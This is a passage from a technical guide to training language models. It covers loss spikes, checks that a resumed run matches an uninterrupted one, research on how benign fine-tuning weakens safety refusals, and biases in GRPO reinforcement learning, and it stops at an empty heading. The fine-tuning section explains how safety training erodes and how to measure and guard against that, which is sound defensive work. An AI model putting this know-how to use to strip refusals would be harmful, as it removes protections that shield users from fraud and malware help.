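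*DeepSeek-V4* also reports that simple rollbacks did not stop spikes from recurring. The team combined a short automatic rollback with a temporary change in how the model assigns tokens to its specialised parts, and limited extreme values inside the network. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports only one isolated spike in a full run, after the team had used detailed monitoring to find and fix several causes of instability. Fixing the cause is better than rolling back repeatedly, because repeated rollbacks select for a path on which the loss looks normal, even if the underlying problem remains.

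### Whether spikes leave lasting damage

Short spikes seem to do little lasting harm to average performance. *Every FLOP Counts* reports that spikes lasting only a few steps have minimal effects, but that longer ones can push benchmark scores close to those from random guessing. *LLM360 K2* (2025), which covers a model with 65 billion weights, also calls most spikes benign, though its developers rolled back two long ones that they judged destructive.

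The K2 Team's final training histories contain 977 spikes across all its models, and the models still score well. Four of them follow nearly the same loss curve when the team divides each curve by its final value, although one kept 30 spikes and another kept 403. This similarity doesn't prove that the spikes were harmless, because dividing by the final value makes the curves meet at the end and would hide a permanent increase in one model's loss.

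Some evidence suggests that loss spikes can do lasting harm. The two PolyPythias runs with unusually low scores both had spikes, and so did the run on Node 6, the faulty machine whose fine-tuned model scored zero. Node 6's spike came near the end, when little training remained to repair any damage. But a spike can also be a symptom of an instability that would have harmed the model anyway. A direct test would start two branches from a checkpoint before a spike, let the spike happen in one and prevent it in the other, then train both on the same data and compare their results on stress tests and for each group. The test would need several repeats to separate the spike's effect from ordinary variation between runs.

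A smooth loss curve also does not guarantee that a run has ended at a good checkpoint. At one checkpoint of the K2 Team's 3.7-billion-weight model, scores fell by about 28 points on a general-knowledge test and about 15 on a mathematics test, without any loss spike. Both scores had recovered by the next checkpoint the team tested.

### Testing whether a run resumes correctly

The best test compares an interrupted run with an uninterrupted one. Engineers can do this with a small model in a few hundred steps:

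1. Run the program for 200 steps without stopping, with deterministic software. At every step, log the identifiers of the examples, the learning rate, the loss, the size of the gradient and a fingerprint of the weights.
2. Run it again from the same start, save a checkpoint at step 100 and end the process completely.
3. Start a new process, load the checkpoint and continue to step 200.
4. Compare the two logs from step 101 onwards. Every entry should match exactly.

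The test should end the process before reloading the checkpoint. If it saves and reloads within one process, the old optimiser state may stay in memory and hide the fact that the checkpoint doesn't contain it. The test should also stop the run after the warmup and in the middle of an epoch. At the boundary between epochs, a data loader that restarts from the beginning may look correct.

The first entry that differs usually identifies the missing item. Engineers should check the entries in this order:

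| First difference | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Identifiers of the examples | Data position or the random state for shuffling |
| Learning rate | Schedule position |
| Loss at step 101 | Weights or the random state for dropout |
| Weights after step 101, despite equal gradients | Optimiser state |
| An update that only one run skips | Loss scale |

Robin recommends the simpler check of running ten steps after resuming and seeing whether the metrics look as they did before. That catches large errors, but batch noise can hide a small one. If the software can't be made deterministic, a better option is to repeat the uninterrupted run several times and measure how much rounding alone makes the logs differ. The example identifiers and the learning rate should still match exactly.

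The team should repeat the test for every change it might make during the real run, such as using a different number of GPUs or data workers. When Mellum 2's developers moved their run to another cluster, one part of the loss shifted because the software accumulated it differently, though they concluded that the shift did not materially affect training. A small test also can't reveal problems that appear only at larger scale. Lablup and its partners found a storage bottleneck on 60 machines that had not appeared in tests on two to four.

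Engineers can also use every real crash to test resuming, with no extra training. If a run saves every 250 steps and crashes 180 steps after a save, it will repeat those 180 steps, and the log already contains their original losses. Software can automatically compare these with the new losses. The first few losses should agree to within rounding error, and the example identifiers should match throughout. If either check fails, engineers can stop the run before it trains further from a faulty restart.

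## Fine-tuning a model that has had safety training

Fine-tuning starts from saved weights and changes the model's behaviour, sometimes more than the team wants. In the last stages of training, developers usually teach chat models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud. If a company then fine-tunes such a model on its own harmless data, the model may refuse these requests less often. This defect can stay hidden because the training loss and the score on the new task can look normal.

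### The first measurements

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, measured this in Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open model from Meta, and in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. They fine-tuned both models on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and answers, and Llama also on a set of questions about images. For Llama they used the officially recommended settings: a learning rate of 0.00002, a batch size of 128 and one epoch. The GPT-3.5 Turbo runs also lasted one epoch. The researchers then sent each model 330 harmful requests, and GPT-4 scored the replies from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of replies with the worst score.

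| Model | Fine-tuning data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (images) | 0% | 18.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's request), which the team used both before and after fine-tuning. The damage was consistently greater for requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for other categories, so an overall rate can understate the problem in one area.

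### Why refusals weaken

When the fine-tuning data contain no harmful requests, the loss doesn't depend on how the model answers them, so no gradient corrects an update that weakens refusals. A small step on the new task raises the loss on safety examples if the gradients of the two losses are more than 90 degrees apart. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that these gradients conflict during fine-tuning. Researchers differ on how best to describe what the model loses.

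One view is that fine-tuning weakens safety training through ordinary catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while learning a new one. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, treat refusing as the old task and the customer's data as the new one. They fine-tuned models on mathematics, sentiment classification and code, and found that established methods for preventing forgetting consistently left fewer unsafe replies than standard fine-tuning. This is only weak evidence for forgetting in particular, since most of the methods have the model rehearse refusals or keep it near its old state, which should help whatever the cause.

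An experiment by Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, is more informative. They fine-tuned a small Llama model on the questions from Dolly and Alpaca, once with the original answers and once with answers the model had written itself. Its own answers did far less damage, so the team concludes that new content or format matters more than the process of fine-tuning. There is a mathematical reason to expect this. If answers y are sampled from the model's own probabilities p(y), the average gradient is zero:

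```
Σ p(y) · ∇ log p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = ∇ 1 = 0
```

At first, only sampling noise moves the weights. The experiment shows that the damage requires answers that shift the model away from its existing behavior, but it doesn't show which feature of those answers is responsible.

Another explanation is that safety training mainly changes how a reply begins. Suppose a model opens its reply to a harmful request with a refusal 99% of the time, which is a log-odds of 4.6. If fine-tuning on direct answers lowers the log-odds by 3, the model answers 17% of such requests instead of 1%. The same shift hardly affects harmless requests, which the model was already answering directly. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* that the loss of safety depended on the length of the training answers, which they attribute to the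 influence of the first few tokens. The explanation also fits a result from *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, in which three methods of safety training changed the weights only minimally on artificial tasks.

A third group of studies looks at the direction in which the weights move. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, followed Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion weights, as it trained on 5,000 Dolly examples. They defined two reference directions, one from the original weights towards a version with extra safety training and one towards an unsafe version. At each step t they measured the movement along each:

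```
p(t) = (θₜ − θ₀) · V / ‖V‖
```

Here θ₀ is the original weights and V is the reference direction. Movement towards the safer version stayed near zero, while movement towards the unsafe version built up throughout the run. As the unsafe movement grew from 0 to 6, a safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The movement then slowed, but the score dropped below 1. Testing a checkpoint early in such a run would give false reassurance.

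Wang and colleagues made the unsafe version by supervised fine-tuning and the safer one by preference tuning. The Dolly run also used supervised fine-tuning, so some of the movement may reflect that method rather than a loss of safety. Comparing the run with a reference direction made from other harmless data would help settle this.

*AsFT*, which proposes a safeguard based on the same idea, reports that changing the weights along the line between an unaligned and an aligned model preserves safety, while changes at right angles to that line quickly destroy safety. In a model with billions of weights, almost any random direction is nearly at right angles to a given line, so the finding suggests that refusals survive only small changes in most directions. All these explanations are compatible, because the weights could drift in a way that makes a refusal's first tokens less likely, and an observer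 would call the result forgetting.

### How learning rate, batch size and epochs change the result

Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama on Alpaca with a higher learning rate of 0.00005 and batch sizes of 16 to 64. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally led to more harmful replies.

Batch size matters partly because smaller batches mean more steps per epoch. One epoch on 14,400 Dolly examples takes 900 steps with a batch size of 16, but only about 113 with a batch size of 128. At a constant learning rate of 0.00002, AdamW could therefore move a weight with a consistent gradient by about 0.018 over 900 steps, but only 0.0023 over 113. Fine-tuning at a lower learning rate preserves more of what the model has already learned, although a higher rate can reduce reliance on shortcuts in pretraining.

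The evidence on epochs is mixed. Qi and colleagues found that more epochs on Alpaca did not necessarily make replies more harmful. In Fraser and colleagues' four combinations of open model and dataset, harmfulness either rose over five epochs or stayed at its raised level. Kim, Kwak and colleagues suggest in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) that the learning rate determines which pattern appears. At a learning rate of 0.00005, the share of unsafe replies stayed high however long they trained. At a lower rate, it fell from 15.56% to 8.56%, with similar or better usefulness. Neither stopping early nor training longer is reliably safer, so a team should test several checkpoints from each run.

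### Whether good settings prevent the loss

Kim and colleagues argue that the loss of safety often comes from poor settings rather than an unavoidable trade-off. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly while varying the learning rate, the batch size, and the number of gradient-accumulation steps and epochs. They gave slower settings more epochs so that a low learning rate did not simply mean less learning. They sent the models 520 harmful requests and counted a reply as safe if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "illegal". The best settings cut unsafe replies from 15.96% to 4.62%. General usefulness, scored from 1 to 10, was 4.46 with the default settings and 4.89 with the tuned ones.

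They also fine-tuned two smaller models on Dolly and ran harder tests on all three. In the next table, each cell shows the result with default settings, then with tuned settings. The last column measures how well the model handles harmless requests, so higher is better.

| Model | Plain harmful requests | Disguised harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 15.96% → 4.62% | 57.50% → 48.85% | 80.48% → 74.76% |
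| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 63.46% → 13.27% | 83.10% → 66.70% | 88.57% → 80.00% |
| Phi-3, 3 billion | 49.04% → 18.27% | 79.95% → 65.65% | 82.86% → 77.62% |

All three models improved a lot on plain requests. But the tuned models also handled harmless requests less well, so part of the gain may come from refusing more requests of every kind. Unsafe replies remained common in Qwen and Phi. The tables give no figures from before fine-tuning, so they don't show how many of these unsafe replies the fine-tuning caused.

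The default run was also fairly easy to improve on. Kim and colleagues say they followed Qi and colleagues' settings, but they used eight examples on each of two GPUs rather than the official batch size of 128. Qi and colleagues found a clear loss of safety even at 128, though with different requests and a stricter definition of an unsafe reply. The official settings would therefore have avoided some of the damage that tuning repaired, but not all of it.

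Fraser and colleagues offer further evidence that moderate settings are not enough to preserve safety training. They trained LoRA adapters for a Llama and a Mistral model with a learning rate of 0.00002 and a batch size of 64, and harmfulness rose substantially for both models on both datasets. However, they did not search for safer settings. They also describe the models as instruction-tuned, but their links lead to the base versions, which would have had much less safety training to lose.

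The choice of data can matter more than the settings. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on samples from ORCA, another harmless instruction set, at most 0.19% of replies were unsafe, compared with 15.96% for Dolly and 18.46% for Alpaca. In *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2025), Chen, Shen and colleagues derive limits on how much safety and new capability a model can have together, which depend partly on how similar the datasets are. Bad settings probably explain much of the safety loss in some published experiments, but a model fine-tuned with good settings may still stop refusing unsafe requests.

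### Safeguards during fine-tuning

The simplest safeguard is to mix in examples of harmful requests with refusals. When Qi and colleagues added 250, 500 or 1,000 of these to Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful replies fell from 31.8% to 21.8%, 19.7% and 22.1% respectively. All three rates are far above the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning, and the largest addition did not work best. Alssum and colleagues had the most success with a method that also stores the original model's logits for each safety example, then penalises the new model for departing from them. The logits preserve more information than the text of a refusal alone.

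Training only a LoRA adapter helped too. In Kim and colleagues' tests on Llama and Dolly, it left 3.72% unsafe replies. They recommend a moving average of the weights, which left 2.70% in their main comparison:

```
new average = η · old average + (1 − η) · current weights
```

In this formula, η is the share given to the old average, not the learning rate. The proposed explanation is that the average retains the original model's safety. But with η at 0.25, the best value reported, the original weights make up only about a millionth of the average after ten steps. If the software instead continued training from the average, the effect would be roughly the same as lowering the learning rate by a quarter. Neither reading easily explains such a large improvement, so other teams should reproduce it before relying on it.

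Another approach penalises the model for departing from its original output probabilities. A strong penalty hinders learning, while a weak one gives little protection. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, vary its strength with a risk score s between 0 and 1:

```
β = β_min + (β_max − β_min) · s
total loss = (1 − β) · task loss + β · penalty
```

If β_min is 0.1 and β_max is 0.9, the penalty's weight is 0.14 for a batch with a risk score of 0.05 and 0.82 for a batch with a risk score of 0.9. The risk score comes either from another language model that judges replies or from a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations before it replies.

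In tests with deliberately harmful training data, five models gave unsafe replies about 97% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning, and this method reduced that to between 2% and 9%. An existing method with a fixed constraint reduced it to between 4% and 14%, so an adaptive penalty isn't needed for much of the benefit. Goel and colleagues report that their method also preserves safety when the data is harmless. In that case the risk score should be low for nearly every batch, which would keep the penalty close to its minimum. A team with harmless data should therefore choose that minimum carefully.

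### Running the same safety test before and after

A held-out test for the new task contains the same kind of requests as the fine-tuning data, so it rarely measures refusals. Choosing settings by usefulness can select the less safe model. On Alpaca, Kim and colleagues' run with default settings scored 4.98 for usefulness, and 18.46% of its replies were unsafe. The run with tuned settings scored 4.67, and 8.08% of its replies were unsafe. They also added random noise to a model's weights. At a standard deviation of 0.004, the model's safety behaviour had disappeared, while its usefulness was declining only slowly.

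The minimum check is to run one safety test on the original model and repeat it on the fine-tuned model from every candidate setting:

1. Fix the harmful requests, the system prompt, the sampling temperature (which controls how random the replies are) and the method of judging replies. Include harmless requests that sound risky, because a model that refuses everything would otherwise pass.
2. Test the original model under these conditions.
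3. Test each candidate, including any quantised copy the team plans to release, and compare the results by category.
4. Repeat the leading candidates with several seeds, and sample more than one reply per request if users will get random sampling.

The repeats matter because the results are noisy. In Fraser and colleagues' most extreme case, models trained with different seeds but the same data and settings fulfilled between 73% and 82% of 440 unsafe requests. Repeated tests of one unchanged model also gave different results, and the spread was generally wider after fine-tuning. Even if none of 440 independent replies is unsafe, the true rate on similar requests could still be about 0.7%.

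Fine-tuning also changes a model's phrasing, which can mislead the method used to judge whether its replies are safe. Kim and colleagues use a keyword test that counts a reply as safe if it contains a phrase from their list. One refusal they print begins "You can't create and distribute fake news" and contains none of those phrases, so the test would count it as unsafe. The test would also count a harmful reply as safe if it mentioned that something is illegal. A team should read a sample of replies from both models to check whether the judging method is equally accurate for both.

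It should also compare the models request by request. Suppose each model answers 20 of the 440 harmful requests, but the original refused 12 of the 20 that the fine-tuned model answers. The averages are equal, but the fine-tuned model has 12 new failures. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) applies this distinction in training by limiting how often safety gets worse instead of adding an average safety loss.

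Teams that fine-tune through a provider's service need the same test, because they can't see which safeguards the provider applies. In 2023, GPT-3.5 Turbo became more harmful after fine-tuning on harmless data. But when Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service in 2025, its harmfulness score fell. They suspect OpenAI had added protections, which it could change again even if the customer's settings stay the same.

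## Setting up reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on scores for its own answers. For mathematics and code, these scores usually come from a checker, a program that compares the final answer with the known one or runs tests. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A faulty checker can train a model to do the wrong thing, and developers may notice only after release. The training algorithm also determines how much each answer and each token counts, and ordinary choices about this weighting can favour lucky guesses, long wrong answers or habits the model already had, even if every score is correct.

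### How GRPO turns scores into updates

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a popular algorithm for this kind of training. It works in five steps:

1. The model generates a group of answers to one question, for example 16.
2. The checker gives each answer a score r, such as 1 for right and 0 for wrong.
3. The software subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage, A.
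4. For every token, the software divides the probability under the current weights by the probability when the model generated the answer. This ratio, w, starts at 1 and changes as the weights change.
5. The optimiser adjusts the weights to increase the objective below, where clip limits w to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. A common value of ε is 0.2.

```
Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

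objective = average over answers i of
            (1/Lᵢ) · Σ over tokens of min( w·Aᵢ, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·Aᵢ )
```

Lᵢ is the number of tokens in answer i. A positive advantage makes the answer's tokens more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. Scores of 1, 0, 1 and 0 give advantages of 1, −1, 1 and −1. If all the answers in a group get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. Many developers also add a penalty for moving too far from a reference copy of the model.

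The clipping rule comes from an older algorithm, PPO, which trains a second network to estimate how well the model should do. GRPO avoids that network by comparing answers within a group. However, every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so rewarding a right answer also reinforces any mistakes made on the way to it.

### When a lucky guess counts as a rare success

With only two possible scores, the advantages depend only on the number of right answers, n₊, and wrong answers, n₋, in the group:

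```
each right answer:   √(n₋ / n₊)
each wrong answer:  −√(n₊ / n₋)
```

For a group of 16, this gives:

| Right answers | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 |

The only right answer in a group therefore counts 3.87 times as much as each right answer in an evenly split group, though both get the same score from the checker. Subtracting the mean accounts for a factor of 1.875, and dividing by the standard deviation roughly doubles it.

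This emphasis is useful if the single right answer came from good reasoning that the model rarely manages. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, examine what happens when it was a guess. They split the chance of a right answer, p, into two parts:

```
p = p_r + (1 − p_r) · p_g
```

Here p_r is the chance of reaching the answer by reasoning, and p_g is the chance of reaching it some other way. On a question with four options, p_g is about 1/4. If the model reasons its way to the answer 10% of the time, p is 0.325, so 69% of its right answers are guesses. GRPO reinforces the text before those guesses as strongly as real reasoning. However, pure guessing rarely produces the largest advantage, which a right answer gets when it is the only one in its group. In groups of 16, guessing gives four right answers on average, and exactly one in only about 5% of groups.

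The problem can also affect datasets without answer options. In the MATH training set, 56% of the problems that Wang and colleagues analysed have an answer of a kind they consider guessable, such as a small whole number. But their estimates for each kind imply that a random answer of the right form would be correct only about 1.5% of the time over the whole set. They also report that choosing at random among the ten most common answers scores 20.6%, but that figure appears to be the share of problems with one of those answers. A random choice among the ten would be right a tenth as often, or about 2% of the time.

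Their proposed fix, SignBalance, gives every right answer an advantage of 1 and every wrong answer −n₊/n₋, so the two sides still balance. They trained a model with 0.5 billion weights on MATH and compared the results:

| Test | Untrained | GRPO | SignBalance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (multiple choice) | 31.9% | 29.5% | 35.4% |
| SAT-Math (multiple choice) | 59.4% | 65.6% | 71.9% |
| GSM8K (open answer) | 47.2% | 49.9% | 49.7% |
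| MATH-500 (open answer) | 48.4% | 56.6% | 53.6% |
| Average of all eight tests | 33.0% | 34.2% | 36.6% |

GRPO improved the model on open-answer problems but made it slightly worse on AQuA, which is multiple-choice. In one example, the GRPO-trained model correctly found that the largest factor of 54,321 other than itself is 18,107, then chose the letter for 121.

The explanation for these results is less convincing than the arithmetic. Almost all the training problems were open-answer, so GRPO can hardly have rewarded lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. All the SAT-Math scores are multiples of 1/64, which suggests that the test had 64 questions and the two methods' scores differed by four of them. The team also picked each run's best checkpoint by its average on these same tests. DAPO, a variant of GRPO that changes the clipping and sampling, averaged 36.3% without this fix. On a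 model with three billion weights, the gain over GRPO shrank from 2.4 points to 1.0.

Wang and colleagues expect the same problem in search agents, models that search over several turns before answering. If the checker scores only the final answer, a path full of useless searches gets the same advantage as an efficient one. With SignBalance, their agent averaged 37.8% on six question-answering tests, against 36.0% for an established agent trained on the same data.

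An engineer can reduce the risk without changing the algorithm by removing the answer options from multiple-choice training questions. If the options have to stay, the engineer can report accuracy separately for multiple-choice and open questions to see whether only one kind is improving.

### How answer length changes the penalty

GRPO's objective averages over the tokens of each answer before averaging over the answers. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −1, each token gets a weight of −1/100 when the answer has 100 tokens, but only −1/1,000 when it has 1,000. Training therefore discourages each token of a wrong answer less when the answer is long, and it favours short answers among the right ones. Test accuracy doesn't reveal either effect because it depends only on the final answer.

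Liu and colleagues, who introduced a variant called Dr. GRPO in 2025, argue that this bias makes answers needlessly long, especially wrong ones. Dr. GRPO removes the divisions by length and by the standard deviation. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, it was no more accurate than ordinary GRPO. Both averaged 34.2% on the smaller model, while on the larger one Dr. GRPO averaged 42.5% and ordinary GRPO 42.8%. The main results don't include answer lengths, so they provide little evidence about the length bias. Wang and colleagues also say that they varied only the calculation of the advantage, so their version of Dr. GRPO may have kept the division by length.

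The underlying problem is the same as in the gradient-accumulation error, where an average of averages gave tokens in short texts too much weight. Pooling all the tokens in a group gives each token equal weight, but a 1,000-token answer then has ten times the total influence of a 100-token one. *Balanced Aggregation* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) treats the way GRPO combines token terms as a source of bias in itself and calls the choice underexplored.

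Papers that say they use GRPO differ in how they combine the per-token terms of the objective. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li et al., 2025) sums them without dividing by length. The software used in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu et al., 2026) averages them over response tokens. Anyone copying a learning rate from a GRPO paper needs to know which form it used, because the sum over 1,000 tokens is 1,000 times as large as the average. AdamW cancels much of a constant difference in scale, but not the difference in weight between short and long answers.

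Engineers can detect the bias by logging the average lengths of right and wrong answers separately. If wrong answers keep getting longer while right ones stay the same length, the division by length is a likely cause.

### What the clipping limit allows

Clipping limits how far an update can profit from changing a token's probability. For a token with a positive advantage, the objective stops rising once the ratio w passes 1 + ε. For a token with a negative advantage, it stops rising once w falls below 1 − ε. With ε at 0.2, the incentive ends at these probabilities:

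| Probability at generation | Positive advantage | Negative advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.008 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.90 | never | 0.72 |

A token with probability 0.9 never reaches the upper clipping limit, because that would require a probability of 1.08, while a rare token with probability 0.01 reaches it after an increase of 0.002. Clipping can therefore favour what the model already tends to write over unusual steps that happened to work.

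The clipping limit removes the incentive to move one token's probability further, but updates for other tokens can still push it past the limit. The limit also resets with each new group of answers. If a token's probability reached the limit in every round, it would take 22 rounds to rise from 0.01 to above 0.5. If the software makes only one update per group, all the ratios should still be 1 at that update, so clipping should have no effect.

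Clipping also changes the model's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over possible tokens. According to *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the upper limit lowers entropy and the lower limit raises it, even when the rewards are random. Engineers can set the two limits separately to control entropy. When entropy falls, the model's answers become more alike but not necessarily more accurate.

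### Why random rewards can improve a model

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, with randomly assigned rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct.

Random rewards should not push a model in any consistent direction. If each answer's reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability, swapping the zeros and ones in a group reverses every advantage. Each possible gradient therefore has an equally likely opposite, and the average is zero. Shao and colleagues propose that clipping breaks this symmetry and amplifies behaviour that was already common. Their main example is "code reasoning", in which the model writes code as part of its answer without running it. The share of such answers rose from 65% to over 90% during training with uninformative rewards.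 Llama and OLMo models, which tend to behave differently, often gained nothing from such training.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues also found that, with random rewards, performance stayed flat under the RL algorithms RLOO and REBEL but rose or fell considerably under PPO and GRPO. When they tested a simple choice problem with no language model, GRPO favoured the options that were more likely at the start, while the plain policy gradient did not.

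Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy rewards, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, while a Llama model could complete only 3.8%. Random rewards might therefore just help the model recall memorised answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested this on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, while random rewards gave at most small and unstable gains.

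Chen and colleagues dispute both explanations. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected only about 0.1% of tokens, and the model often improved when they turned it off. They also calculate that the unclipped part of the update is typically at least 17 times as large as the correction from upper clipping. This calculation is weaker evidence than the runs without clipping, and doesn't rule clipping out on its own. Under random rewards the unclipped part averages to zero, so a consistent correction one seventeenth its size would add up to more after about 300 steps.

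These runs also weaken the idea that lower entropy causes the gains, because entropy fell with clipping and rose without it, yet accuracy could improve either way. Turning clipping off is risky, however. Without it, the accuracy of one Llama model distilled from a stronger reasoning model rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but around step 150 its gradients exploded and its accuracy dropped sharply. The same model also improved with clipping on, which suggests that the effect isn't limited to Qwen.

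Instead, Chen and colleagues argue that stronger models benefit because they produce fewer wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce. They define the damage from random rewards as the positive push that right answers lose compared with correct scoring. For a group of G answers of which n are right, the average damage is:

```
average damage = n · (G − n) / G
```

With 16 answers, the formula gives 4 if eight are right and 1.75 if either 14 or two are right. Its value equals the total push that correct rewards would have given, so a small value means only that there was little to gain or lose. This may help explain why strong models fluctuate less, but not why they improve. The team also divides the damage by type of error and finds that wrongly rewarded answers account for a smaller share of it in stronger models, but this doesn't explain what raises accuracy either.

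Mao and colleagues tested whether answer quality alone could explain the difference. They took two checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, one from the end of pretraining and one from shortly after mid-training began. Each checkpoint generated a set of answers, and the team trained both checkpoints on both sets with identical random rewards. Each row of the table summarises 16 runs of 500 updates.

| Source of the answers | Checkpoint trained | Starting accuracy | Best final accuracy | Average gain |
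|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Pretraining | 2.5% | 9.5% | 0.6 points |
| Pretraining | Mid-training | 13.5% | 80.0% | 4.5 points |
| Mid-training | Pretraining | 2.5% | 14.0% | 2.9 points |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5% | 57.0% | 13.7 points |

The later checkpoint gained more from the same material, so the model being trained must matter too. In another experiment, the team replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When the whole prompt was random tokens, no run scored above 23% at any evaluation. Mao and colleagues conclude that random updates can make a model better at using abilities it already has, if the prompt brings them out.

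Their runs also suggest that clipping is not necessary for random updates to improve a model. In an earlier set of 55 runs, no token's ratio left the range from 0.8 to 1.2, yet some models still improved. Even without clipping, random updates can help or harm a model on average because their effects on behaviour need not be symmetrical. If a step in one direction raises accuracy by three points and the opposite step lowers it by one, a coin flip between them gains one point on average.

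The gains were unreliable. Across 12 mid-training checkpoints, the average change under random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three checkpoints gained more than ten points on average. The best of many runs is therefore a poor predictor of how a single run will turn out.

Much of the improvement may also concern the form of the answers. The main scoring program accepted the last number in a response if it found no marked answer. A stricter program required the answer on its own line in the requested format. In the checkpoint study, 15 runs with random rewards scored at least 50% under the main program. All 15 scored below 50% under the stricter one, and 11 scored zero. The models did produce more correct numbers, but a product that reads answers from a fixed format could not have used most of them. Responses were also limited to 96 tokens, so some models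 might have improved just by reaching an answer sooner.

*Checking the Checkers* calls the question open, partly because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. The experiments without active clipping show that clipping isn't necessary for the gains, though it may still affect their size and direction. Memorising test problems can't explain improvement on newly generated ones, but OLMo's mid-training data included similar arithmetic problems, so the models may have been using methods they had already learned.

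There is no agreed explanation, but a gain of 20 points on one model clearly isn't good evidence that a new reward works. The team should repeat the run with random rewards and several seeds, and credit the new reward only with the gain beyond what random rewards produce. It should also use problems written after the model's training data was collected and, as Shao and colleagues recommend, test more than one family of models.

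### How on-policy training becomes off-policy

GRPO's basic calculation assumes that training is on-policy, meaning the answers come from the same model that the update is about to change. Large systems usually run one program to generate text quickly and another to compute gradients. Even with identical weights, the two programs give the same token slightly different probabilities. This training-inference mismatch makes nominally on-policy training slightly off-policy.

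Let π_train be the probabilities from the training software and π_gen those from the generation software. For one position in an answer, the two gradients are:

```
intended:  Σ π_train(y) · A(y) · ∇ log π_train(y)
actual:    Σ π_gen(y)   · A(y) · ∇ log π_train(y)
```

The sums run over all possible tokens y. If a token has a probability of 0.010 in the training software and 0.012 in the generation software, it appears 20% more often than it should, so its expected contribution to the gradient is 20% too large. More samples reduce the noise but not this bias.

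The mismatch affects clipping differently depending on which program supplies the old probability for the ratio w. If the generation software supplies it, w may differ from 1 before any learning. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) points out that some tokens then start beyond the clipping limit, while others have less room to move in one direction. With ε at 0.2, a token's ratio that starts at 1.15 can rise by only 0.05 before clipping removes the incentive to raise it further. If the training software recalculates the old probabilities, w starts at 1 and clipping works as intended, but the answers still come from the wrong distribution and the logged ratios no longer show the mismatch.

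Small numerical differences can distort probability ratios even within one training program. Mao and colleagues made one update per group, so the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one should have been exactly 1. Their software calculated the old probabilities in evaluation mode and the new ones in training mode. In 1,057 of 434,000 steps, at least one token's ratio was below 0.8 or above 1.2. The weights hadn't changed between the two calculations, so numerical differences are the likely cause.

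The mismatch grows with the length of the answer, because the probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities. The next table shows how far apart the two programs would be for two hypothetical kinds of error in each token's log probability. In the first, the errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.01. In the second, every error is 0.001 in the same direction.

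| Answer length | Typical factor, random errors | Factor, one-sided errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 tokens | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| 10,000 tokens | 2.7 | about 22,000 |

A brief test with short answers could miss a mismatch that matters once the model reasons at length. Errors that all go in the same direction are much more dangerous than errors that go in both directions, even when each is only a tenth as large.

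### Comparing the remedies for the mismatch

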